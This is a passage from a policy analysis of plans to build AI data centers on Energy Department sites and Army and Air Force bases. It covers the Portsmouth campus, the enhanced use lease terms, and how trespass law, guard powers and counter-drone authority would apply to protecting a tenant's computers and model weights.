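The other 2 GW is harder to explain. Cooling and power equipment also use electricity, but Baxtel lists the campus's total power use as only 1.04 times that of its computers, which would put the buildings' needs at about 8.3 GW. The ratio may be a yearly average, in which case the campus would need more power on hot days. SB Energy may also want spare capacity or be counting projects beyond the 17 buildings.

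The planned power plants would also total 10 GW, a separate figure that is easy to confuse with the size of the complex. OpenAI won't need most of that generation at first. The first 800 megawatts of the campus should be ready in 2028 and will draw mainly on the existing grid, according to Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*.

### How much of the campus is on federal land

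Federal land appears to make up about 5 percent of the Portsmouth campus. According to Baxtel, an SB Energy subsidiary leased 189 acres of the Portsmouth site in February 2026 for the first data center building, and the whole campus is 3,700 acres. The estimate is rough because Baxtel is a secondary source and the department's spokesman was still talking in August about completing and signing a Portsmouth lease. He may have meant a further lease, or the February one may have left some terms open.

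SB Energy's own filings concentrate on private land, but the acreage varies:

- On May 28, 2026, it told the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency that the 10 GW complex would occupy about 1,016 acres of private land.
- In SB Energy's *FAST-41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center*, an application to a federal program that coordinates permits for large projects, it put the complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the federal site.
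- By November, its latest Ohio filings covered less than 500 acres, according to Forster (2026), in *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*.

Read literally, the first two filings leave none of the 10 GW for the federal site. When Forster asked whether SB Energy was planning two complexes, a spokesperson said the 10 GW was a combined total for federal and private land and that the company had not decided how to split it. The federal Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) also describes an Energy Department site "combined with nearby private land".

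SB Energy changed the project area partly to avoid a cultural site, and said it also wanted the parcels to be contiguous. The smaller acreage in November doesn't mean the company has moved buildings onto federal land. The Ohio application concerns damage to streams and wetlands, and SB Energy told Forster that the application does not cover every project on the campus.

The clearest evidence is in the SEC filing, in which SB Energy acknowledged that most of the buildings would not be on Energy Department property, as Salley reported. If only the first of the 17 buildings is on federal land, the federal share is about 6 percent of the computing capacity. That figure depends on the directory's account of the lease, because the filing is also consistent with a larger federal share, such as five buildings.

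The term sheet that Pike County (2026) published on November 18 describes the campus as "several thousand acres of real property at and around" the technology campus, a description that doesn't separate federal from private land. The entire federal site covers only 3,475 acres, and much of it still needs cleaning up, so an area that large almost certainly includes a good deal of private land.

The tax terms also suggest this. SB Energy would pay local governments in return for a 15-year property tax exemption on each building. Forster reported that the company would pay no property tax on the federal site because the government owns the land, so a county exemption would be worth little there. But the county calculated its $1.5 billion total by applying the same annual payment to all 17 buildings, so the figures can't show which buildings would be on federal land.

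The federal share could grow if the faster cleanup that SB Energy has promised to pay for makes more federal land available in time for the later buildings, which the company plans to deliver by 2032. Forster could not determine how much of the former plant was ready for construction, and the cleanup will probably continue into the next decade.

For now, most of the campus seems likely to lack the main physical advantage of federal land, a buffer of government-owned land around the site. The private parcels in the original Ohio application were mostly farmland north and east of the plant, and the government doesn't own the fields beyond them. SB Energy could buy more land as a buffer, as any developer could.

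### From groundbreaking to construction

The March groundbreaking was largely ceremonial. In SEC documents quoted in early September in Four Points News' *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026), the company said two of its other projects were under construction and Portsmouth was still "under development".

SB Energy needs a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers to disturb streams and wetlands on the private land. In late September the Permitting Council said the change to the project area would delay it. By mid-November the company was starting to grade a limited area for which it already had permits. Forster said the company expected to begin building the first 800-megawatt phase before the end of the year.

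Its agreement with the county was also incomplete. *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* (Salley, 2026) reports that the commissioners approved the term sheet on November 18, hours after negotiators finished it at 1:30 a.m. The term sheet is not binding, and the county's lawyer said at the meeting that no money would arrive until the parties signed a definitive agreement.

The draft terms also allow for a smaller campus. SB Energy would owe $120 million of the $1.5 billion whether or not any building operated, and the rest would depend on how many buildings it completed. A separate $300 million would come in three parts, as the company financed the first, third and fifth buildings. SB Energy was considering waiting until December or possibly next year to raise money on the stock market, later than people had expected, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until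 December or Later for an IPO*.

### What officials have said about security at Portsmouth

The Permitting Council calls Portsmouth a "frontier training" data center, the kind of facility for which the security argument is strongest. The council and the Department of Energy both say the data center could strengthen national defense. They seem to mean that its computers could be useful for defense work, since neither describes any protection for the building or the models inside it.

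At the groundbreaking, Wright said the investment would attract other industries to the site to be near the power and computing, according to the Department of Energy. That would be good for a region that lost its enrichment plant, but it would make the federal land less isolated, because every new employer would bring staff, visitors and deliveries.

OpenAI promised annual public reports on local hiring, water, energy and community spending. In describing the announcement, Forster mentions no commitment on security. The company may still have defenses, since it has good reason not to publish their details. But the Energy Department could disclose whether federal guards will patrol the leased parcel, since that wouldn't help an attacker much.

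One building on federal land could still help with security. At 472 megawatts, it would have nearly 16 times the power that OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4, so the company could do its most sensitive training there and other work on the rest of the campus. But if OpenAI then served customers from the buildings on private land, it would have to copy the model's weights to them, because the weights have to be wherever the model runs.

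## Data centers on Army and Air Force bases

Since October 2025, the Army and the Air Force have offered land for data centers on 19 bases. A base seems to suit the security argument better than a closed uranium plant because it is still in use and guarded. But that advantage depends largely on where the parcel is. The services are offering land they can spare, and some of it is at the edge of the base, close to houses and shops.

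| Offer | Bases | Lease | What the service would receive | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, winter 2025–26 | Fort Bliss, Dugway, Fort Hood, Fort Bragg | 50 years | Rent in cash or in kind, reportedly including computing | Conditional choice of Carlyle (Fort Bliss) and CyrusOne (Dugway) in March 2026; no final deal at Dugway in early December |
| Army, November 2026 | Nine bases, including Fort Hood and Fort Bragg | 25 years | Rent and backup power | Bids due January 18, 2027 |
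| Air Force, October 2025 | Arnold, Davis-Monthan, Edwards, McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst, Robins | Up to 50 years | Rent and first refusal on power generated at the site | No bids for Arnold; outcome elsewhere unclear |
| Air Force, April 2026 | Elmendorf-Richardson, Eielson and Clear, all in Alaska | Unclear | Cash rent | Bids were due June 29, 2026; outcome unclear |

### How an enhanced use lease works

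The Army and Air Force both rely on section 2667 of Title 10 of the US Code, which lets a military department lease out land that it doesn't currently need but intends to keep. The law doesn't cover "excess" property, meaning land the department no longer needs at all. The services call a long commercial lease under this law an enhanced use lease.

Most of the terms in the process outlined below come from the U.S. Army's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), a solicitation for bids at four bases.

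1. The Army identifies land it can spare. It offered tracts at two Texas bases, Fort Bliss and Fort Hood, as well as at Utah's Dugway Proving Ground and North Carolina's Fort Bragg. Bidders could ask for all or part of a tract.
2. Companies compete. The Army's stated goal is the highest financial return, but it can choose a bidder that offers less rent than another.
3. The Army conditionally selects a company for a site and negotiates with that company alone. The Army Corps of Engineers conducts the talks.
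4. The two sides sign a term sheet, which is a summary of the main terms. The Army then reviews the project's environmental effects before construction starts.
5. The lease runs for 50 years, with a possible extension. The tenant pays in cash, in kind or both, and the total must be at least the fair market value, which the Army determines by appraisal.
6. The tenant finances, builds, owns and runs the data center. Before the lease ends, it must restore the land to its earlier condition.

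The government may keep land ownership, regulatory authority and inspection rights throughout, according to Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026).

It is unclear how much security, such as Army patrols, a tenant could get written into its lease. The Army attached a sample lease to the solicitation and warned bidders that its substantive terms were not open to further negotiation. But after choosing two companies, it said they would negotiate to "finalize lease and other terms".

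### Land in exchange for computing

The Army told bidders that their projects had to be viable without Army money or commitments, but it expects to use some of the computers. *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (Nieberg, 2026) described the arrangement as land in exchange for access to computing power. The Army would get a dedicated portion of that power for AI-driven weapons and decision-making systems, according to The Washington Times (2026). *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers*, from the property news outlet Bisnow, also reported that the Army would be entitled to a percentage of each site's capacity.

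It is unclear what percentage of the computing the Army would receive. If the computing counts as rent in kind, the Army's share plus any cash must be worth at least the appraised value of the lease. The appraised rent for a tract of desert may be low compared with the value of the computing done there, so the legal minimum might entitle the Army to only a small share, though it could bargain for more.

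Under the plan for Fort Bliss, the developer would use most of the capacity for its own business and the military would have a more secure portion, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Military data would presumably be protected under military rules, but there is no public standard for the commercial portion. An AI company that rented computers from the developer would probably be in the less secure commercial portion, even though its model weights might be worth more to a foreign intelligence agency than much of the Army's data.

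Major General Curtis Taylor, who commands Fort Bliss, has come closest to making the security argument for putting data centers on a military base. He said that building them there is so useful because the Army has to protect its servers, and gave the example of a cloud database of soldiers' pay and entitlements. The argument applies most clearly to the Army's own data, since Taylor did not promise the same protection to commercial customers.

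The Department of the Air Force, by contrast, has said it expects mainly commercial use, and that any Air Force office that wanted computing would have to arrange it outside the lease. In Alaska it went further, telling bidders to leave government purchases of computing or power out of their business plans, according to ClearanceJobs' *Air Force Eyes Arctic AI Boom With New Data Center Push* (2026). If the Air Force has none of its own data in a building, it has less reason to assign its own guards there.

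### Fort Bliss

In March 2026 the Army chose the investment firm Carlyle for negotiations over about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, next to El Paso. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) projected that the first computers would be operating in fiscal year 2027, which ends on September 30, 2027. A month later David Fitzgerald, the deputy undersecretary of the Army, spoke of about 100 megawatts of computing by the end of 2027, which could mean three months after that fiscal year ends.

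The complex would need 3 GW by 2029, according to Fitzgerald. El Paso's electric utility can generate about 2.9 GW in total. In April, Army officials thought gas turbines were the most likely power source, but they did not know whether the utility, Carlyle or another company would build them.

The Army has not published a cost for Fort Bliss or Dugway. Each project would require billions of dollars of private investment, according to Bloomberg's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026), and Bisnow put the combined total at $4 billion. That is almost certainly too low for the finished projects, since Meta's data center in El Paso, near Fort Bliss, will cost $10 billion and need only 1 GW. The $4 billion may cover only a first phase, or it may exclude the computers.

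Carlyle had no definitive agreement with the Army in April. *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center* (Escobar, 2026), which El Paso's member of Congress sent to the Army Secretary on May 21, suggests that the two sides had not signed a term sheet by then. The Army expected to start the environmental review almost immediately after signing and to finish it before the end of 2026. It is unclear whether the Army has kept to that schedule.

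### Dugway Proving Ground

The Army chose CyrusOne, a data center company owned jointly by KKR and BlackRock funds, for a project on about 1,201 acres at Dugway, a test site in the Utah desert. The Army projected initial operations in fiscal year 2029. Bisnow gave the project's size as 1,000 megawatts, while the Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians put its demand at 500 megawatts, according to KSL's *Goshute Indian tribe voices opposition to U.S. Army data center proposal*. The tribe may have been describing an early phase. It has 134 members and opposes the project because it fears for its groundwater.

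In a fact sheet that KSL quoted, the Army said the data center would meet its computing needs for AI, drone swarms and command systems. CyrusOne's chief executive called the project "commercially driven", so military and commercial users would probably share this site too.

Dugway is in a remote area near the Nevada border, about 75 miles southwest of Salt Lake City. Few outsiders would have an innocent reason to linger there, so surveillance is harder to hide than in El Paso. Banta (2026) reported in *The Army greenlit a large data center in Tooele County* that in early December 2026 the county still listed the project as conditional and said there was no final deal.

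### The nine-base solicitation

The Army did not name a developer for Fort Hood or Fort Bragg in March. It included both among the nine bases in a second data center solicitation, issued on November 19, according to J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026). The other seven are Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington, Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, Fort McCoy in Wisconsin, Fort Rucker in Alabama, Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky, Tooele Army Depot in Utah and Sierra Army Depot in California.

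The new leases would last 25 years, half as long as those at Fort Bliss and Dugway, though the Army may extend them. The Army prefers bids that combine a power plant with a data center. It will consider a power plant alone but not a data center alone. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that if the public grid fails, the site must be able to supply power within an hour and sustain it for at least 14 days. New Pentagon rules will require most bases to be able to run without outside supplies for at least three months, so 14 days of backup power would meet only part of that requirement. Bids are due on January 18, 2027.

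These terms suggest that the Army now wants electricity more than computing. The solicitation belongs to the Strategic Capital Initiative, which the Army began in February 2026 to bring private equity and investment-bank money into defense infrastructure (Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). Earlier that year, in June, the Army had asked developers to bid on power plants alone at seven bases (Jamison, 2026, *Army Issues RFP for Commercial Power Generation Under Strategic Capital Initiative*). By September it had conditionally chosen three developers for six bases (Patel, 2026, *Army Selects Three Developers for Commercial Power Projects at Six Installations*).

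A data center next to a power plant would buy a large, steady supply of electricity, which could make the plant worth building even if the base alone would use too little power. If the Army mainly wants a reliable buyer of electricity, it may care less whether the data center trains frontier models or hosts ordinary websites, and it may not plan the site's security around model training, the more sensitive use.

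### The Air Force's offers

On October 15, 2025, the Air Force offered about 3,100 acres at five bases: Arnold in Tennessee, Davis-Monthan in Arizona, Edwards in California, McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey and Robins in Georgia. More than 2,100 of those acres were at Edwards, according to AVweb's *Air Force to Lease Base Land for Private AI Data Centers*. The Air Force required each project to have at least 100 megawatts of new demand and $500 million of investment. It later said a developer could begin with a smaller phase if the project would pass 100 megawatts in a reasonable time.

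The first deadline was November 14, 2025, and the Air Force expected to choose companies in January, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*. The schedule slipped, and companies in the selection process still had until May 29 to submit proposals for Arnold. *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*, Miller's announcement for the base, reports that none did and gives no reason. The outcome at the other four bases is unclear.

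In April 2026 the Air Force offered another 4,700 acres in Alaska, at Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson, Eielson Air Force Base and Clear Space Force Station. The land had room for up to 12 data centers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers*. A procurement database's summary of the U.S. Air Force's *RFLP Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development at Joint Base Elmendorf Richardson* (2026) gives some of the terms. The service would accept payment only in cash, not in kind. It set no date by which a data center had to open, but tenants would owe rent during development. It would consider nuclear reactors as a power source. The Air Force extended the deadline by a month, to June 29, and it is unclear whether anyone bid.

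Under the Alaska terms, the Air Force would charge for emergency services by the call, so crews from the base would apparently respond to a fire or an accident at the data center. Energy Department tenants at Oak Ridge would not get this service by default. Emergency response on call does not imply that the base would also provide guards to patrol the site.

### Inside or outside the gates

The Air Force, which plans to move its fences where it can, told bidders in Alaska that dedicated access points were possible.

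The Army has been less explicit about access and has not said publicly who will check people at the entrance to the Fort Bliss site. The parcel is near where the Loop 375 highway meets Montana Avenue, just east of an immigrant detention center. Escobar described it as adjacent to the base's fence and to residential neighborhoods. Bidders had to submit their own plan for access to the site, which suggests the Army does not intend to send everyone through an existing gate.

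Fort Bliss has more secluded land, but in discussions before Escobar's letter, Army representatives suggested that sites farther inside the base could interfere with training and testing. Escobar was unconvinced because the base is larger than Rhode Island, and urged the Army to consider moving the data center farther from homes.

Other bases may also have little secluded land to spare. A service can lease only land that it doesn't need, and it often uses the well-protected interior of a base for training, testing or storage. At Fort Hood, one parcel in the first solicitation was within half a mile of homes and businesses. At Fort Bragg, several were within a mile of civilian areas and half a mile of civilian housing, according to Nieberg. Even on a large base, a developer's parcel may have a public road on one side. A spy would then choose the side facing the town, where the buffer would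 be narrower than on the base side.

The position of the fence also determines who vets the workforce. If the data center is inside the fence, the base checks builders, technicians and delivery drivers, which gives the tenant some screening that an ordinary landlord wouldn't provide. If the data center is outside and has a separate entrance, the tenant decides whom to admit and must vet them itself, much as it would on private land, though the base may keep some police powers over the parcel.

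### The risk to the host base

A commercial data center also exposes the base to people who would otherwise have no reason to be there. A large project needs electricians, pipefitters, equipment suppliers and security contractors for years, and then permanent staff and customers' engineers. A foreign intelligence agency may find it easier to place someone with a cooling subcontractor than in an Air Force unit.

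A data center worker might be able to observe military activity without entering the guarded area. Edwards is the Air Force's main flight test center and home to the program for the B-21 Raider, a new bomber. The U.S. Air Force's *Commercial Data Center RFI*, an early request to industry, covered up to 620 acres at Davis-Monthan, south of the flightline, where aircraft park and prepare to fly. A worker there with a legitimate job could count and photograph aircraft and note when they leave, day after day. A new fence would stop that worker from walking onto the base but wouldn't block the view. People can already watch many airfields from public roads, so the added risk depends on how much more they could see from the parcel.

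A separate fence at the edge of the base reduces this risk but leaves the tenant less protected. Moving the data center farther inside would protect the tenant better but bring its workers closer to military secrets. Screening everyone to military standards would help both sides, but it would cause delays that the Air Force is trying to spare its tenants.

The data center could also draw an attack. In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to a Guardian report that Nieberg cited. Escobar warned of "soft-target vulnerabilities" at Fort Bliss and asked for a classified briefing. The Army had already picked the location, but its representatives told her they had not finished their anti-terrorism and force protection assessments. Because an enemy already has reason to attack an Army base, the data center may add little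 to the risk soldiers face, but it may add more to the risk for families living beside the fence.

If a base under the November solicitation relies on its tenant's power plant during a blackout, anyone who sabotages the plant could also harm the base. The Army would then have its own reason to guard the plant, which might also help protect the computers next to it.

An enhanced use lease does not automatically exclude foreign-owned companies. According to The Texas Tribune, the Army chose Hanwha Defense USA, which has a South Korean parent, in January 2026 to build a $1.3 billion munitions factory under such a lease at Pine Bluff Arsenal. The arsenal is also one of the nine bases in the November solicitation, so an AI developer there would have a foreign-owned neighbor it did not choose. South Korea is an ally, however, and the Army presumably vetted the company.

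The Army's first solicitation required that projects not conflict with the base's ongoing work. In Alaska, the Air Force reserved the right to terminate leases and required tenants to follow national security provisions. It also barred bidders from surveying the land with drones, though this may have been for flight safety. These conditions give the base ways to deal with a tenant it comes to distrust, but give the tenant much less protection from people on the base.

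## Who may control the ground, the gates and the air around a leased parcel

A company that leases part of a federal site can use the land, but does not necessarily get the government's power to keep people away from it. Congress gave the government that power through several laws, each covering particular kinds of property. How much that power helps a tenant depends on where the parcel is and what the government chooses to do there.

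### From the outer boundary to the vault

The Energy Department divides its sites into security areas, often one inside another. Few sites have all of them.

| Area | What it protects | Who may enter | What guards do |
|---|---|---|---|
| General access area | Visitor centers, public roads and other open ground | Anyone | Patrol occasionally |
| Property protection area | Government buildings and equipment | Staff and approved visitors | Check identification; may inspect bags and vehicles |
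| Limited area | Classified information and smaller amounts of nuclear material | People with a security clearance, or visitors with an escort | Check clearances; search some people entering and leaving |
| Protected area | Larger amounts of nuclear material | Cleared people with a reason to be there | Watch an alarmed fence; search people, vehicles and packages |
| Material access area | The material most useful for a nuclear weapon | A few people, usually in pairs | Search everyone on the way in and out |

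On a large reservation, the outer boundary can be miles from the innermost fence. Much of the land in between may have only warning signs and an occasional patrol.

A commercial data center normally holds neither classified information nor nuclear material, so the department would have little reason to put it in a limited area or anywhere more secure. The tenant probably wouldn't want that either, since its staff would need clearances or escorts. At most, the tenant could realistically expect to be in a property protection area, where guards check badges but don't search everyone.

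Guards at military bases check identification at the gate and can search vehicles without suspecting the driver of a crime. Inside, the base commander can set up restricted areas around aircraft, weapons or command centers.

Guards at both kinds of site may use reasonable force to stop or remove an intruder, but they may use deadly force in far fewer situations. Energy Department guards may use it only as a last resort, mainly to prevent death or serious injury, or to stop someone from stealing or sabotaging a nuclear weapon or the material for one. Military guards may also use it to protect assets that the Defense Department has designated as vital to national security. Without such a designation, a guard generally couldn't use deadly force to stop someone from stealing a drive that holds model weights.

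### Trespass on Energy Department land

The main trespass law for Energy Department sites is section 229 of the Atomic Energy Act, 42 U.S.C. 2278a. It allows the department to make rules on entry and on bringing in weapons or explosives. According to the U.S. Code's *Trespass on Commission installations*, the rules can apply to any "facility, installation, or real property" in the department's custody or under its administration. (The Atomic Energy Commission was one of the department's predecessors.)

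The penalty for willful trespass depends on whether the land is enclosed. The U.S. Code sets a maximum fine of $1,000 for trespass on open land. If a fence, wall or other barrier encloses the land, the maximum is a $5,000 fine, a year in prison or both. The department's regulations give higher maximum fines, $5,000 for open land and $100,000 for enclosed land, because Congress later raised fines for federal crimes in general.

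The *Trespass* section of the Code of Federal Regulations prohibits "unauthorized entry" on property "subject to this part". A property qualifies only if the department designates it in a Federal Register notice and posts signs at the entrances and along the boundary, so federal ownership alone is not enough. A tenant that wants this protection has to check whether the designation includes its parcel and whether the signs are still up after construction.

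Besides government buildings, the statute covers property that needs a license under the Atomic Energy Act, including private nuclear power plants. Congress has extended the law to private buildings it considered dangerous enough, but not to data centers. If a developer built a licensed reactor beside its data center, the statute would cover the reactor even if it didn't cover the data center.

Section 161k of the same act allows the department to authorize guards, including its contractors' guards, to carry firearms and make arrests without a warrant. They can arrest someone for any federal offense committed in front of them, or for a federal felony if they have reasonable grounds. A contractor's guard can make an arrest only if the suspect is in the area of the offense or fleeing from it.

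Congress also limited these guards to enforcing the criminal provisions of the Atomic Energy Act and laws about US property in the custody of the department or certain related bodies. A guard who saw a stranger climb a posted fence could arrest that person for trespassing. The tenant's chips and model weights are not US property, so if one of the tenant's technicians walked out with a stolen server, the guard might have no federal power to make an arrest and would have to call the local police or the FBI. Some guards may have further powers under state law.

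### Entry to a military base

Two laws protect military land. Under 18 U.S.C. 1382, a person can go to prison for up to six months for entering a base for a prohibited purpose, or for returning after an officer in charge has removed them or ordered them not to return. Under 50 U.S.C. 797, anyone who willfully violates a posted security regulation for Defense Department property can go to prison for up to a year. Those regulations can control who enters and leaves any property under the department's jurisdiction, administration or custody.

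Neither law has an exception for leased land. The closest Supreme Court guidance is *United States v. Apel* (2014). The commander of Vandenberg Air Force Base in California had banned a protester, who kept returning to an area beside a public highway that crosses the base. The protester argued that the first law didn't apply there because the Air Force didn't have exclusive possession of the area. The Court unanimously held that the law did apply, because the area was within the commander's area of responsibility.

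The reasoning probably extends to a leased parcel. If a public road doesn't automatically take land out of a base, a lease shouldn't either. But the commander at Vandenberg had kept the right to make rules for the road. If a lease gave the tenant complete control over who entered, a court might find it harder to conclude that the base commander was still in charge of the parcel.

The commander's power to exclude people can also work against the tenant. In *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961), the Supreme Court upheld a Navy commander's decision to exclude a short-order cook on security grounds. She worked for a private company that ran a cafeteria at a naval weapons factory, and she never got a hearing. A base commander might exclude a data center engineer in the same way. A tenant inside the gates would need lease terms that cover such exclusions and what happens if the base locks down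 while the tenant's staff are outside.

### Whether a leased parcel inherits these powers

The government keeps title to the leased land, so federal trespass laws can still apply. This doesn't oblige anyone to enforce them for the tenant's benefit.

Police jurisdiction varies, even between sites owned by the same department. On a federal enclave, where the state has given the federal government exclusive jurisdiction, federal authorities handle ordinary crimes. On other sites, federal and state authorities both have jurisdiction. On much federal land, the government has only an owner's rights and any special powers Congress has given it, and state or local police handle crimes such as burglary and assault.

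In its 2025 list of possible sites, the Department of Energy described Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York as a federal enclave. It didn't specify the type of jurisdiction for Idaho, Oak Ridge, Paducah, Portsmouth or Savannah River. A single reservation can have more than one type, because the government often acquired the land piece by piece. A lease doesn't normally change the jurisdiction, but a sale or transfer could. The department noted that the Fermilab parcel could go back to the state of Illinois, in which case the federal trespass rules would probably stop applying.

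It's also unclear who would pay for the guards. In its first solicitation, the U.S. Army ruled out contributing anything, so bidders couldn't count on free patrols. Bidders had to submit their own plans for cyber, physical and supply-chain risks, according to DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*.

A tenant might be able to pay for federal guards, perhaps through a service contract like those the Energy Department has encouraged in Idaho. But the government would presumably still direct them, and in an emergency that threatened both the data center and a store of plutonium, they would go to the plutonium. A tenant that needed guards to put its building first would have to hire its own.

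The government has a stronger reason to impose security rules if it is also a customer. Federal purchasing contracts typically include physical and information security requirements, according to Perkins Coie. If the Army rented part of a data center, those requirements might apply only to that part.

The location of the fence may matter more than any of this. Edwards Air Force Base's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* advertises parcels along the inside of the base's perimeter, with the security benefits of "military-patrolled federal property". The Air Force plans to move the fence where it can, which would put those parcels outside it. They would still be federal property, but the military would patrol them only if someone decided to continue patrols beyond the new fence.

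The two extremes are an industrial park at Oak Ridge and a parcel deep inside Savannah River.

The Oak Ridge park has no access restrictions of its own, so an outsider could legally drive close to the data center, and the first barrier would be the tenant's fence. The Energy Department could designate the parcel and post signs, which would make trespass a federal offense. Otherwise, the tenant would rely on Tennessee law and local police.

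At Savannah River, anyone trying to reach a data center deep inside the site would first have to cross government-controlled land. Federal guards might stop them miles away to keep strangers away from the nuclear work, and the tenant would benefit even if its lease didn't mention guards. The Department of Energy also requires a permit for any activity on any tract of the site, so nobody could legally start building next door without the department knowing. Other users of the site can object before a permit is granted.

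This is the best case for relying on the site's existing perimeter, and it depends more on the parcel's location than on the lease. The case would no longer hold if Amentum's parcel turned out to be at the edge of the site, or if the department later moved the boundary to give the data center its own entrance. Even the interior is not completely closed, since South Carolina Highway 125 runs through the site and is open to the public.

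The Idaho site is larger, but the Energy Department has less control over it in some ways. The department owns only about 11 percent of the site, and the rest is public land that the government has set aside for the laboratory. The department's trespass law can cover both, because it extends to land in the department's custody or under its administration. But US highways cross the site, and ranchers graze livestock on parts of it. The stricter checks are at the separate groups of laboratory buildings, so a data center in the desert between them might need its own gate and guards, even miles inside the boundary.

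### The air above the parcel

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controls the airspace over a leased parcel, not the private landowner or the base commander. Jamming or shooting down a drone is normally a federal crime, so even government guards need special permission from Congress to do it.

The military's authority to act against drones comes from 10 U.S.C. 130i, *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, which Congress last amended in December 2025. It allows troops and Defense Department staff with security duties to track a drone, warn its operator, jam it, take control of it, seize it or destroy it. Contractors may do so only if they have a contract with the department and certified training. A tenant's guards wouldn't qualify just because they worked on a base.

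These powers protect only a "covered facility or asset". The Defense Secretary must identify it through a risk assessment, and it must directly relate to a mission on a list that includes nuclear deterrence, missile defense, the storage of explosive munitions and major test ranges. Edwards, Arnold and Dugway are major test ranges, so the military might be able to act against a drone over a data center there if the drone is close enough to something on the list.

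The list also includes other property that the department owns, leases or operates, if the public doesn't have regular, unrestricted access to it. The Secretary must find each site "critical to the national defense" and certify it to the Transportation Secretary, the Attorney General and committees of Congress. A leased parcel could meet the ownership test because the land would still belong to the department. But it would be difficult to argue that a data center running only commercial chatbots was critical to national defense, and easier if it also ran the Army's command systems.

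The Pentagon has made its counter-drone powers easier to use. The Department of War's (the administration's new name for the Defense Department) *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland* describes guidance signed on December 8, 2025. Commanders may now respond beyond the base's fence line. Unauthorized surveillance of a designated facility now counts as a threat, and the heads of the military services can designate facilities themselves.

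This could help a tenant whose parcel is outside a relocated fence but still near something the base protects. It may not help if the drone is targeting only the data center. Commanders have found the rules confusing, and a report described by Task & Purpose found that some leaders didn't know which of their facilities were covered. The power expires at the end of 2030 unless Congress extends it, while the Fort Bliss lease would run for 50 years.

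The Energy Department's drone power used to be in 50 U.S.C. 2661. Congress repealed that section in December 2025 and moved its contents to 10 U.S.C. 6227, with a different definition of what it covers. The old wording covered facilities that the United States owned or contracted to store or use special nuclear material, which means plutonium and certain kinds of uranium, according to the U.S. Code's *Protection of certain nuclear facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*. Under the current text, in the U.S. Code, the Energy Secretary can choose facilities from two groups:

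- those that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) owns or has under contract, "including any facility that stores or uses special nuclear material"
- national security laboratories and nuclear weapons production facilities.

The change seems to help Savannah River, which the NNSA operates, more than the other sites. Other parts of the Energy Department run Idaho, Paducah and Portsmouth. Idaho has nuclear material, but the phrase about such material most naturally describes NNSA facilities and doesn't add others. If that reading is right, most of the land that the department has offered for data centers now falls outside its drone power, unless the NNSA has facilities or contracts there. Even at Savannah River, the tenant would own the building, so the Secretary would probably have to designate the surrounding site.

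Federal agencies have also had trouble using these powers near cities. In February 2026, border officials at Fort Bliss fired a Pentagon laser at what they took to be drug cartel drones. The next day the FAA temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's airport, according to The Cipher Brief. Jamming can also interfere with the radar, communications and GPS of passing airliners. Five departments, including Defense and Energy, signed an agreement in November on testing and using counter-drone systems (Vincent 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*). The FAA will review the systems and can restrict airspace if it thinks they need more safeguards. The departments did not publish the agreement, so it's unclear whether it affects tenants.

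### What an ordinary owner could do

A private owner away from any federal site already has many of the same powers over its land. It can fence the land, refuse entry to anyone, and search people as a condition of entry. It can hire armed guards who meet the state's requirements, and they can use reasonable force to remove intruders. Most states also let private citizens make arrests in some circumstances, although a company takes a legal risk if its guards make a wrongful arrest.

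| Power | Private owner elsewhere | Tenant at the edge of a federal site | Tenant deep inside a guarded site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse entry to the building | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Control the surrounding land | Only what it owns | Little or none on the public side | The government can, for its own reasons |
| Search people | At its own entrance | At its own entrance | At its own entrance, after any checks by the government |
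| Trespass law | State | State; federal if the land qualifies | Federal, and often state as well |
| Arrest | Local police; limited powers for private guards | Mainly local police | Federal guards for some offenses; police or the FBI for others |
| Action against drones | Certified state or local police | Police; federal staff if they are protecting a covered facility | The same, with a better chance that a covered facility is nearby |

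Federal penalties for trespass can be heavier than state ones. In Ohio, ordinary trespass carries up to 30 days in jail, compared with up to a year for willfully entering enclosed Energy Department land. But a foreign intelligence officer willing to risk an espionage charge is unlikely to be deterred by the difference. The federal power is useful mainly because it lets guards stop people on land that the data center's owner doesn't control.

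The advantage against drones has recently shrunk. The defense bill that President Trump signed on December 18, 2025 gave state and local officials power to deal with dangerous drones, according to Bloomberg Law's *Counter-Drone Powers Expand After Trump Signs Defense Bill* (2025). Once trained and certified, police can act against a credible threat to places such as critical infrastructure, according to *Drone Mitigation Authorities Included for State and Local Law Enforcement*, a notice from AAAE, an association of airport executives. Critical infrastructure probably includes a large data center. The owner still can't jam a drone, but it can ask local police to prepare for one.

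Private owners may also be able to keep lawful drones away, because the FAA has proposed letting owners of critical infrastructure request flight restrictions. In a July 2026 comment, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, objected that the proposal would require owners to prove too much about their own vulnerability (FDD 2026). Flight restrictions would make it easier to tell a suspicious flight from a hobbyist's, though they wouldn't physically stop a hostile drone.

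### Roads, rivers and cables

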